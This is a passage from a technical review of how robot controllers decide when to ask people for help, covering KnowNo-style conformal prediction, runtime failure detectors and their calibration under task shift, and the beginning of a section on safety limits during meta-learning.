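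Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had more success with a larger set of real recordings, from a Franka arm. The set covers 13 tasks, each with 30 successful and 30 failed episodes, so a constant forecast of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. A temporal-difference forecaster that used the VLA's internal features had a Brier score of 0.150 and an AUROC of 0.80 on tasks from its training data. The average of the raw action probabilities had an AUROC of 0.49 on the same tasks. Confidence on a real robot can therefore be informative, but this forecaster learned from dozens of outcomes for each task, and a controller has no such outcomes for a task it hasn't tried before.

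## How can a robot decide when to ask for help?

A robot can use its confidence to decide when to ask for help even if that confidence is badly calibrated. Conformal prediction makes this possible by setting a confidence threshold from past cases whose correct answers are known. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that follow written instructions. In its system, KnowNo, a large language model (LLM) chooses the next action from a text description of the scene, and a separate set of existing skills carries it out. KnowNo is a planner, not a meta-learned controller, and doesn't learn new tasks, but it deals directly with ambiguous cues.

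For a single action, KnowNo works as follows:

1. The LLM receives the instruction, a description of the scene and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D.
2. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
3. The LLM reads the full list and assigns a probability to each letter.
4. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.
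5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Comparing the letters instead of whole sentences avoids favouring actions with short descriptions, since language models tend to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of scenes in which a person has marked the correct option. Each scene gets a score:

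score = 1 − probability of the correct option

A high score means that the LLM thought the right answer unlikely. With N scenes and an allowed error rate ε, the cutoff q is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

and the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are 19 calibration scenes and the allowed error is 10%, so k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. The robot receives the instruction "put the bowl in the microwave" in a kitchen with two bowls.

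| Option (hypothetical) | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | Yes |
| C. Put the plastic bowl beside the microwave | 0.04 | No |
| D. Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.03 | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.01 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", option A might have had a probability of 0.95, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

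If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the correct option passes the threshold set by the 18th score. With fewer than nine calibration scenes, even the highest score would be too low a cutoff for a 90% guarantee, so the robot would have to keep every option.

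This argument doesn't require accurate probabilities. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual LLM, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, the new model favoured the letters D and E regardless of content. KnowNo still reached its target of 85% correct plans, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L.

### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that

P(correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

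Ren and colleagues need several assumptions to turn this into a guarantee about completed tasks. The calibration scenes and the new scene must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Independent draws from one task distribution meet this condition, but moving to a different kind of kitchen may violate it. The correct action must also be among the options. Option E covers actions the LLM failed to list, but then the person must supply one. The text must describe the relevant objects, the person must answer correctly, and the robot's skills must work.

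The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new scenes. With 19 calibration scenes, about 5% of possible sets give a threshold that keeps the correct option less than 77% of the time. Ren and colleagues use 400 scenes and choose a stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%. Labelling 400 scenes took them about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for longer plans.

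Like an average success rate, this guarantee can hold even when the robot does poorly on some kinds of instructions. If a fifth of instructions are ambiguous, a robot could meet a 90% target while keeping the correct option every time for clear instructions and only half the time for ambiguous ones.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If the robot's list has two or more options and the correct one is missing, the person can see this and stop the robot. If the list has only one option and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking. The guarantee limits these errors overall, but not the share that occur without the robot asking for help.

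### Plans with several steps

Longer plans need a different calculation, because each action changes the scene for the next. If errors are independent, a 90% guarantee on each of five steps could leave only a 59% chance of getting all five right.

Ren and colleagues instead treat the whole plan as one case. They score a calibration plan by its worst step, the step where the correct option had the lowest probability. If the correct options in a three-step plan had probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the plan's score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. They calculate the cutoff from these scores as before and use it at every step of a new plan.

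If the worst step passes the threshold, every other step does too, so the correct option is available at every step. The robot then takes the correct action each time, with help where necessary, and never enters the unfamiliar situations that follow a mistake. Covering the worst step requires a lower threshold, which leaves more options at each step, so the robot asks for help more often.

Some steps have several acceptable actions, such as fetching either of two sodas. The calibration then uses the acceptable action to which the LLM assigns the highest probability. For the guarantee to hold over several steps, the person must also choose the most probable acceptable action, even if they would prefer another.

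### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated table with coloured blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), a number ("a few blocks") or a position ("next to the green bowl"). They ran 200 trials of each method on each type of ambiguity. KnowNo stayed closest overall to the target success rate of 85%, and the other methods missed it by more as the instructions became more ambiguous.

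The main alternative, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches the target. This would work if the LLM's probabilities were accurate. In the real-robot tests below, Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation, which makes the help rates comparable. "No Help" always takes the most probable option.

| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
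|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the sorting test, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's tastes, but the LLM had information about only some of them. The arm asked for help at 58% of steps with KnowNo and 72% with Simple Set. In the kitchen test, a mobile robot put away or threw out objects, and some instructions had an unsafe interpretation, such as heating the metal bowl.

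The kitchen robot produced correct plans in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of tasks, below the 85% target. Most of the gap must come from failures in the robot's skills, which the guarantee assumes are perfect. A user who wants 85% of tasks completed would need a stricter target for the plan, better skills or both.

Per 100 trials, KnowNo asked for help in 67 and completed 25 more tasks than No Help, or about 2.7 requests for each extra success. In many of those 67 trials, the robot would probably have acted correctly without help. It asked this often partly because Ren and colleagues designed the tests to be ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less.

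An independent benchmark, *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), suggests that knowing when to ask is still difficult. It contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one ambiguous and one clear in each pair, and sorts the ambiguous ones by whether a good robot should ask. The robot should always ask about personal preferences, such as which of two mugs to use, but rarely about common sense, such as whether to wash vegetables for a salad. Needless questions about safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave, are more acceptable.

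Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, two other conformal methods and two simpler ones with four LLMs. None of the five methods worked well, and the researchers conclude that an LLM's token probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. A conformal guarantee can still hold when these probabilities are poor, but the robot has to ask for help more often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes fine-tuning the LLM to produce smaller sets of remaining options, and reports lower help rates than its baselines.

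### Teams of robots

Planning is harder for a team of robots. If each robot can choose among 28 actions, two robots have 784 possible joint actions, and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) avoid this in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* by having the robots choose in turn. Each robot's LLM is given the choices so far and scores only that robot's 28 actions. The method, S-ATLAS, uses the worst-step calculation from KnowNo but counts every choice by every robot as a step. The guarantee therefore covers the whole mission, and a user can see which robot is uncertain.

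If more than one action remains for a robot, the team of robots can first try choosing in a different order. This removed the uncertainty in two of five scenarios with three robots. If more than one action still remains, the robot asks a person for help.

Wang and colleagues tested S-ATLAS on 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, 94.6% of the plans were correct and the robots needed help with 4.4% of decisions. With a target of 95%, 96.6% of the plans were correct and the robots needed help with 8.1% of decisions. With Llama 2-7b, a weaker LLM, the robots needed help with 25% of decisions at the 90% target and 40% at the 95% target.

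These help rates are per decision, so they are not directly comparable to KnowNo's much higher rates. At a rate of 4.4%, ten robots making ten decisions each would ask for help four or five times per mission. The example missions state explicitly which object goes where, so most requests probably came from the LLM's difficulty with planning rather than from ambiguous instructions. As with KnowNo, the guarantee assumes that the robots carry out their plans without error.

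Having the robots choose actions in turn reduced both requests for help and planning time compared with a centralised planner, which scores joint actions. For two robots and a 90% target, S-ATLAS with Llama 3-8b had a help rate of 8% and planned in 4 minutes, compared with 30% and 24 minutes for the centralised planner. Wang and colleagues then tried a centralised version that needed less computation, in which GPT-3.5 wrote four joint actions, as in KnowNo. The list contained a valid action in 95% of planning steps for one robot, but in only 48% for three robots and 20% for ten. In a large team, "an option not listed here" would often be the right answer, and the person would have to do much of the planning.

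### From plans to movements

KnowNo asks about a plan before a separate skill carries it out, but a VLA produces movements directly and usually has no way to ask. According to *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), the VLAs studied output movements for every input, even an empty instruction, because their training data include no examples of waiting. People phrase requests in many ways, as commands, desired outcomes or hints. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) reports that a VLA's performance on the same physical task varies substantially with the phrasing.

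Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, built a robot that can ask questions before it moves. A small vision-language model, which takes both images and text, decides whether an instruction is ambiguous and, if so, asks questions until it can write a clear one. It then passes the clear instruction to a second network that controls the arm, or refuses if the object is missing or the action is unsafe. Lin and colleagues trained the vision-language model on 1,150 artificial dialogues, then froze it while they trained the arm controller on 410 demonstrations. When they let even part of the vision-language model change during this second stage, it completely lost its ability to clarify instructions.

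They tested the system on 11 real tasks, with 20 trials each. The instructions were vague, such as "put the fruit on the plate" when there were several fruits on the table. The results table gives success over the whole process, from first instruction to finished job.

| System | Instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | Ambiguous | 82.7% |
| π0 with a large model that asks questions | Ambiguous | 78.2% |
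| π0 | Clear | 79.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Clear | 20.5% |

Ask-to-Clarify did about as well with vague instructions as π0 did with clear ones. Its lead of eight trials in 220 is too small to show that it is better. It also succeeded at nearly the same rate when given clear instructions, so its failures must come mostly from the arm's movements. On the hardest task, dropping a cube through a slot, it succeeded only half the time.

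Lin and colleagues don't report how often the robot asks unnecessary questions, and their system has no conformal guarantee. Asking a question also can't help when the robot understands the job but can't do it.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address that case by giving the robot a third choice, which is to request a physical demonstration. Their method, UPS, works with a diffusion policy, a network that can generate many different movements for the same scene. They say it would also work with a VLA that can do this, but they didn't test one. It has four steps:

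1. Generate ten possible movements and use a second network to predict what the camera would see after each.
2. Have a vision-language model describe each predicted outcome in words.
3. Add "none of the above", and use conformal prediction to choose which descriptions to keep.
4. If one outcome remains, carry out the movement. If several remain, ask the person which they want. If only "none of the above" remains, ask the person to guide the arm, and learn from the correction.

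The options now describe what the robot's own movements are likely to achieve, so UPS allows for plans that may fail. It still relies on the predictions and descriptions being accurate.

Asking the vision-language model directly for probabilities made it overconfident. If all ten movements put a block in the right-hand hole, the model would favour that hole even for the instruction "use my dominant-hand side". UPS therefore first prompts the model for what the person might mean, and then for how well each outcome fits each meaning. Because the person might be left-handed, "none of the above" gets some probability.

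When a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, an earlier system without calibration improved success by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. By asking questions, UPS raised success on ambiguous instructions by another 15 points, or three more successes in 20 trials. Yuan and colleagues also measured the share of timesteps that involved a person, and compared UPS with two ways of deciding when a person should take over.

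| Task | UPS | A person watches and decides | Several policies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Asking for help when policies disagree leads to many needless requests, because there are often several good ways to grasp a cup. The figures that show an advantage for UPS count each question as a single timestep, a fraction of a second, however long the person takes to answer. That advantage therefore depends partly on the assumption that answers take almost no time.

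### A threshold based on completed tasks

Another way to avoid assuming perfect skills is to set the threshold by watching whether the robot finishes its tasks. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a VLA that adapts without changing its parameters. At each step, the VLA looks up demonstrations from similar scenes and uses them as extra input, which makes it closer to a meta-learned controller than KnowNo is.

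Relevant demonstrations don't always lead to the right action. In one trial, the VLA had to put a bowl on a cabinet and found demonstrations of that task, but still moved the bowl away from the cabinet. Liu and colleagues therefore train an extra output to predict how far the VLA's next action will be from an expert's. The training includes deliberately unhelpful demonstrations, some from the wrong task. If the predicted error is above a threshold λ, an expert supplies the action.

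Choosing λ is a statistical test:

1. List K possible thresholds in advance.
2. Run the robot with each threshold on the same N calibration tasks, with an expert available, and count the failures F.
3. Calculate the chance of F or fewer failures if the true failure rate were exactly the maximum allowed, ε.
4. Accept the threshold if this chance is at most δ/K, where δ is the acceptable risk of approving a bad threshold.
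5. Use the accepted threshold with the fewest expert actions.

Dividing δ by K corrects for testing many thresholds, any of which could pass by luck. Suppose ε = 20%, δ = 5%, N = 100 and K = 10. A threshold passes only if the robot fails at most nine of the 100 tasks. With just one candidate, the limit would be 13 failures. Testing all ten thresholds takes 1,000 episodes, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

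The method raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of VLA without help, in tests on four groups of LIBERO tasks with three VLAs. It met its target in most settings. Some of that success is due to the expert, who supplied the difficult actions.

If no expert is available, the robot can only decline to act, which can prevent harm but doesn't give it the information an expert's answer would. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to decide when to decline. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a robot that declined 22% of the time had a net success rate of 70%, compared with 68% for one that always acted.

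### The burden of answering

A help rate counts requests but doesn't measure how much trouble they cause. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a household robot about their belongings by choosing what to explain, answering its questions after finishing a task, or answering its questions during the task. Overall workload was about the same in all three conditions. When the robot asked questions, people felt less need to keep track of what it didn't know. But questions during the task had the highest average interruption score, 3.20 compared with 2.28 for questions afterwards.

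A robot may need an answer before it's a convenient time for the person to give one. For example, it has to know which bowl to heat before it starts the microwave. It could still wait for a natural pause in the person's work. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which interruptions in the middle of a task caused more errors, delay and anxiety than interruptions between tasks.

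Better questions can also reduce the burden. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), the robot asks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty. Suppose a person is equally likely to mean any of four cups. Two are red and two are blue, and three of the four have handles. Asking about colour always leaves two cups, which provides 1 bit of information. Asking about the handle provides only 0.81 bits on average, because the most likely answer still leaves three cups. If two questions are equally informative, the robot asks about the feature that people find easier to recognise.

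Some researchers combine success and questions into one number. *PACT* (2026) defines

clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

This measure can favour a robot that never asks. If each request in KnowNo's kitchen test counts as one question, KnowNo scores 0.87 / 1.67 = 0.52 for its plans, while No Help scores 0.62. The formula applies the same trade-off between questions and mistakes whether the robot uses the wrong mug or heats a metal bowl.

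A robot could instead weigh the cost of each question against the harm it might prevent. The earlier rule for when to attempt a task, with a success worth 1 and a failure costing c, extends to questions. If a question costs k and the answer always leads to success, asking is better than acting when

k < (1 − p)(1 + c)

where p is the chance of success without help. If p is 95% and a mistake does no harm beyond the lost success (c = 0), a question is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.05. If a mistake could start a fire and c is 100, the limit is about 5, so the robot should ask even if the question is a serious nuisance. This rule needs a calibrated p, which KnowNo doesn't require. But KnowNo uses the same threshold for every instruction, so it is no more cautious about the metal bowl than about the mug.

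## Do the warnings still work on unfamiliar tasks?

KnowNo's threshold keeps the correct action among the robot's options at a chosen rate, such as 90%, but that rate is an average over tasks. Suppose 90% of cases involve familiar tasks, where the robot keeps the correct action 95% of the time. The other 10% involve unfamiliar tasks, where it keeps the correct action only 45% of the time. The overall rate is

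0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

so the guarantee holds exactly, even though the robot discards the correct action in more than half of the unfamiliar cases.

If the robot then moves somewhere with more unfamiliar tasks, the guarantee fails. The threshold and the two rates stay the same, but the lower rate has more weight in the average.

| Share of unfamiliar tasks in deployment (hypothetical) | Correct action kept |
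|---|---|
| 10%, as in calibration | 90% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 100% | 45% |

The calibration data can't reveal this drop, because it depends on which tasks people later give the robot.

### Setting an alarm for a robot in motion

The same problem affects failure detectors, which watch a robot while it acts. A detector calculates a score at every step and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Several recent detectors set this threshold with a version of conformal prediction that uses only successful episodes:

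1. Split the successful episodes into two groups.
2. Use one group to calculate the average score at each timestep.
3. For each episode in the other group, find the largest gap between its score and that average at any timestep.
4. Choose a margin that covers these gaps in all but a fraction α of the episodes, and add it to the average.

The threshold can therefore rise and fall over the course of a task. Each episode contributes only its largest gap, much as KnowNo scores a whole plan by its worst step. If a new successful episode comes from the same distribution, the chance that it triggers any alarm is at most about α.

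Limiting false alarms doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures. A detector that raised an alarm in a random 5% of episodes would meet a 5% limit on false alarms but miss 95% of failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) notes that a guarantee about detecting failures would require examples of failures, which can be dangerous to collect.

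### Detectors that learn only from successes

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, developed the detector FAIL-Detect and compared several scores for it. The most consistent score comes from a network trained to convert observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a standard normal distribution. When an observation is unlike those in the demonstrations, the network tends to produce an unusually long vector, so the detector uses the squared length as its score.

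The tests used policies that each do one job, not VLAs or meta-learned controllers. With α set to 5%, balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so guessing would give 50%. Both figures use the best score in each test, which can only be identified afterward.

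Xu and colleagues also changed the conditions. In simulation, they raised a camera by 10 cm partway through the task, and the thresholds from familiar episodes still worked. On the real robot, they crumpled a towel that the robot had to fold and put a spatula beside it. In another task, they gave the robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one to wipe up a spill. With the same thresholds, some detectors then raised an alarm in nearly every successful episode. The robot still folded the crumpled towel in 29 of 50 trials, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have interrupted 29 successful attempts.

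Some of these alarms may have been justified. Xu and colleagues observe that successes under the new conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggest they should perhaps count as failures. But the score alone doesn't show whether the detector is reacting to a jerky movement or a green towel. Huang and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for VLAs, which routinely encounter new scenes and instructions.

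FIPER, the detector that Römer and colleagues built, tries to avoid such false alarms by requiring two signs of trouble at once. One is a run of unfamiliar observations. A network learns from successful episodes to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights, and its prediction error rises when the observations are unfamiliar. The other sign is that the policy has no clear plan. FIPER has the policy generate between 30 and 256 possible movements, divides the space around the robot into cells, and calculates the entropy

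−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of movements that fall in a cell. If half the movements go left around an obstacle and half go right, the entropy is 1 bit. If they scatter evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. Variance would be a poor substitute, because it is high whenever there are two good routes that lie far apart.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, again with single-task policies. They changed details such as block sizes, the position of a target or the starting position of a chair. The table averages the results over the five tasks.

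| When the alarm sounds | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs present | Conformal band, as above | 72% | 16% |
| Both signs present | Separate limit at each timestep | 91% | 35% |
| Either sign present | Conformal band, as above | 98% | 82% |

The separate limits have no overall guarantee, because a long episode has many chances to cross one of them. The conformal band has a guarantee, but its false-alarm rate is still too high. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%, so the rate should have averaged at most 5.5%, but it was about three times that. One likely cause is the changed conditions, which most of the test episodes included. Another is that the researchers trained the network for unfamiliar observations on the same episodes they used for calibration, which the proof doesn't allow.

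The calibration sets were also small, with ten successful episodes for each of the two real tasks. By the same ranking argument as for KnowNo, ten episodes are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

How useful such a detector would be depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose it fails in 100 of 1,000 episodes. At the rates in the first row of the table, the detector would raise 72 correct alarms and 144 false ones. At the rates in the second row, it would raise 91 correct and 315 false. A person responding to every alarm might soon start to ignore them.

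### From seen tasks to unseen ones

FAIL-Detect and FIPER were tested with changes to a known job. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, examined whether a detector trained on some tasks works on others. Their detector is for VLAs and learns from both successful and failed episodes. At each step, a small network turns the VLA's internal features into a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total. (This is the version called SAFE-MLP. Another version uses an LSTM.)

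The method depends on failures having something in common across tasks. This seemed true in simulation for one VLA, π0-FAST. When Gu and colleagues plotted its features on ten LIBERO tasks, failing episodes from different tasks fell in the same region.

They trained the detector on some tasks, calibrated it on other episodes of those tasks, and tested it on new tasks. To keep elapsed time from revealing which episodes failed, as it may have in the VLAConf tests, they scored all episodes of a LIBERO task at the same timestep, set by the length of the shortest episode.

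The real-robot test used 13 tasks on a Franka arm, three of them unseen and chosen at random. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| VLA and benchmark | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| π0, SimplerEnv (simulated) | 89.5 | 84.8 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8 | 64.2 |

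In simulation the detector keeps most of its ability to rank failures above successes, but on the real arm it loses more than half of its advantage over guessing. Every other method Gu and colleagues tried on the unseen real tasks did worse. They suggest that the real tasks, which range from closing a door to unfolding a cloth, were too varied for their failures to look alike. The features of successful and failed episodes also overlapped much more on the real arm than in simulation.

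If the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, the drop in AUROC from 86.8 to 64.2 means that an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate detects 22% of failures instead of 62%.

Averages also obscure differences between unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues repeated the test for π0 on LIBERO with three random choices of unseen tasks, and the AUROC had a standard deviation of 12 points. A detector with a good average AUROC may therefore be close to useless on a particular unseen task.

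The threshold may not carry over to new tasks even when the ranking does. On three of the five benchmarks, including the real arm, successful episodes of unseen tasks set off more false alarms than the chosen limit allows. One of the three was π0 on LIBERO, where the AUROC hardly changed. This can happen if every score on a new task is higher by the same amount, because failures still rank above successes but more successes cross the threshold.

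Gu and colleagues attribute the excess to a difference between the calibration and test scores. Their calibration sets contained many episodes but at most ten tasks. As with success rates, extra episodes of the same tasks provide little information about how much scores vary across tasks.

### Calibrating on deliberate changes

One fix is to include the expected changes in the calibration data. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this for SAFE in *SAFECAST*. They added distracting objects to familiar scenes and reworded the instructions, then ran the VLA again and recorded whether it succeeded. On a real arm, they also changed backgrounds and introduced some new objects and tasks. They used the resulting episodes to train the detector and to set its threshold.

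They then tested the original and modified detectors under changed conditions. Their main measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed failures)

averaged over false-alarm limits from 10% to 90%. Higher is better. The last column is for a detector that raises an alarm in every episode.

| VLA and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always raise an alarm |
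|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in all four tests. For π0 on the real arm, though, both have a lower F1 score than a detector that always raises an alarm. Such a detector is useless in practice, but it gets a high F1 score when failures are common, and its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the test episodes failed. Still, the comparison shows that failure detection on real robots has much room for improvement, even with SAFECAST.

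For each VLA, the repair took about 60 extra episodes on the real arm. Some of the training can happen in simulation. A detector trained on simulated episodes and calibrated on changed real ones did better than one trained and calibrated on only the smaller set of real episodes.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may fail under changes they didn't include. The method also mixes familiar and changed episodes, so its limit on false alarms applies only to the average across them. If most of the calibration episodes are easy, the threshold can meet that limit overall while raising far too many false alarms under one kind of change.

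### A separate threshold for each group

Another fix is to calibrate each kind of task or setting separately. In the opening example, a separate threshold for unfamiliar tasks would raise their rate from 45% to 90%. The robot would have to keep more options on those tasks, so it would ask for help more often.

Xu and colleagues tested this repair on their two-armed robot. They set a separate threshold for each condition, using successful episodes from that condition, and this generally improved detection compared with thresholds from familiar episodes alone. The robot has to know which condition it is in, which is easy when an engineer has put down a green towel but harder when nobody has noticed the change. The method also needs enough successes in every condition. With one diffusion policy, the robot succeeded in only about half of its trials with the green towel, so collecting 20 successes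 would take about 40 attempts.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If engineers know how common each group will be in deployment, they can give more weight to the groups that will become more common:

weight = share in deployment / share in calibration

Suppose unfamiliar tasks make up 10% of the calibration set and 50% of deployment. Each unfamiliar case then gets a weight of 5 and each familiar case a weight of 0.56. The threshold has to cover 90% of the total weight instead of 90% of the cases, with a small allowance for the new case. This restores the 90% average as long as the scores within each group have the same distribution as before, but it doesn't ensure 90% in each group, and the rates could be 98% for familiar tasks and 82% for unfamiliar ones.

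Weighting also makes the data less informative by reducing the effective number of cases, which a standard formula gives as (Σw)² / Σw². With 400 calibration scenes, 40 of them unfamiliar, the result is 144. If the calibration set contains no examples of a group, reweighting can't help, because there are no cases to give more weight to.

### Learning from feedback

A robot can also adjust its threshold as it works, without knowing how the tasks have changed. KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, so a higher q keeps more options. After each case, the robot could update q by the rule

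q ← q + η(m − ε)

where m is 1 if it discarded the correct option and 0 otherwise, ε is the allowed error rate and η is a step size. With ε = 10% and η = 0.05, each miss raises q by 0.045 and each correct set of options lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one case in ten is a miss.

Adding up the updates over N cases gives

average error rate = ε + (q at the end − q at the start) / (ηN)

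Since q can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, the last term shrinks as N grows. With these settings, the error rate is within 2.1 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 cases, whatever order the tasks arrive in. After 100 cases, the formula guarantees only that it is within 21 points. Many of the errors could also come just after a change, before the threshold has had time to adjust.

The rule requires feedback on every case. If KnowNo acts without asking, someone still has to tell it whether its action was correct. With a failure detector, if an alarm stops the robot, no one can find out whether the attempt would have succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting α while the robot is running, but leave this to future work.

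### Calibrating across tasks

The approach most similar to meta-learning uses past tasks to learn how far a threshold based on a few examples is likely to be wrong:

1. For each past task, set a provisional threshold from a few examples.
2. Use the rest of that task's data to find how much higher the threshold should have been.
3. Rank these corrections and choose one near the top, by the same rule that KnowNo uses for its scores.
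4. For a new task, set a provisional threshold from a few examples and add the chosen correction.

With 19 past tasks, adding the 18th smallest correction gives a 90% chance that the threshold for a new task is high enough. This guarantee is about new tasks, so it addresses the weakness in SAFE's calibration, but it requires many past tasks with plenty of data for each. With K past tasks, the guarantee can be at most K/(K + 1). SAFE's seven seen LIBERO tasks could therefore support at most 87.5%, and its three seen tasks for each SimplerEnv robot at most 75%.

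The new task must also come from the same distribution as the past ones. Twenty pushing tasks would show how much thresholds vary between pairs of objects, but not what threshold a lifting task needs.

| Repair | What it requires | Tested with these detectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Add deliberate changes | Episodes with known outcomes under the expected changes | Yes, on a real arm (Rajaprakash and colleagues) |
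| Separate thresholds | A known group, and enough successes in each | Yes, on a real two-armed robot (Xu and colleagues) |
| Reweighting | Each group's share of deployment, and examples from every group | No |
| Updates from feedback | The correct answer or outcome after each case | No |
| Calibration across tasks | Many past tasks, and a few examples of the new one | No |

### A new kind of task

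A robot has no record of its own successes and failures on a new kind of task, and all five repairs depend on such a record or on similar past tasks. A detector can still flag the task as unfamiliar, as UnLiMiTD does from the cue and FIPER does from the camera images, but the towel experiments showed that unfamiliarity is only loosely related to failure. SAFE looks for failure more directly, and its results on the real arm suggest that what it learns from ten tasks transfers only partly to three others.

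Neither SAFE nor the other detectors here have been tested on a meta-learned controller. Such a controller often has the advantage of starting with a demonstration of the new task. FAIL-Detect learns its score from demonstrations, so a similar detector could perhaps use this one to learn what success looks like. But the demonstration shows the demonstrator succeeding, and the alarm threshold has to allow for the controller's own movements, which may be clumsier. Even if the demonstration counted as one of the controller's successes, a threshold based on a single episode could only limit the false-alarm rate to 50%.

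The remaining option is to let the robot try the task under supervision and record the outcomes. A 10% limit on false alarms requires at least nine successful episodes. A robot that succeeds half the time would need about 18 attempts, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time would need about 90. Calibration therefore takes longest on the tasks the robot is worst at, and until it is complete, something other than the calibrated alarm has to prevent harm.

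## Can a controller stay safe while it is still learning the task?

A controller that adapts by trial and error has to act before it knows its task. PEARL, for example, follows its first guess at the task for a whole episode. A robot moving an unfamiliar crate has to push it to find out how heavy it is, but a push that suits a heavy crate could send a light one into a wall. Asking a person may not help, because the person may not know the weight either.

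Several methods try to keep the controller within a safety limit while it is learning. They differ in how strict the limit is and in what the designer has to provide in advance.

### Limits on average and limits in every state

Li and colleagues, who developed a safe meta-learning method called ISDAC, point out that most earlier work limits only the expected cost of a trajectory. Each unsafe step has a cost, and the controller must satisfy

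E[ cost₀ + γ cost₁ + γ² cost₂ + … ] ≤ d

where d is the limit and γ is a discount factor below 1. Because this is an average, safe episodes can make up for unsafe ones. Discounting also makes later violations count for less.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) tests its method on a grid where each step into an unsafe cell has a cost of 10. Costs are discounted by a factor γ of 0.9 per step, and the average total per episode must not exceed 1.5. An agent that enters an unsafe cell once, after five steps, adds 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 to that episode's total, so it could do this in a quarter of all episodes and still meet the limit. After 19 steps, the same violation adds only 1.35, so the agent could commit it in every episode.

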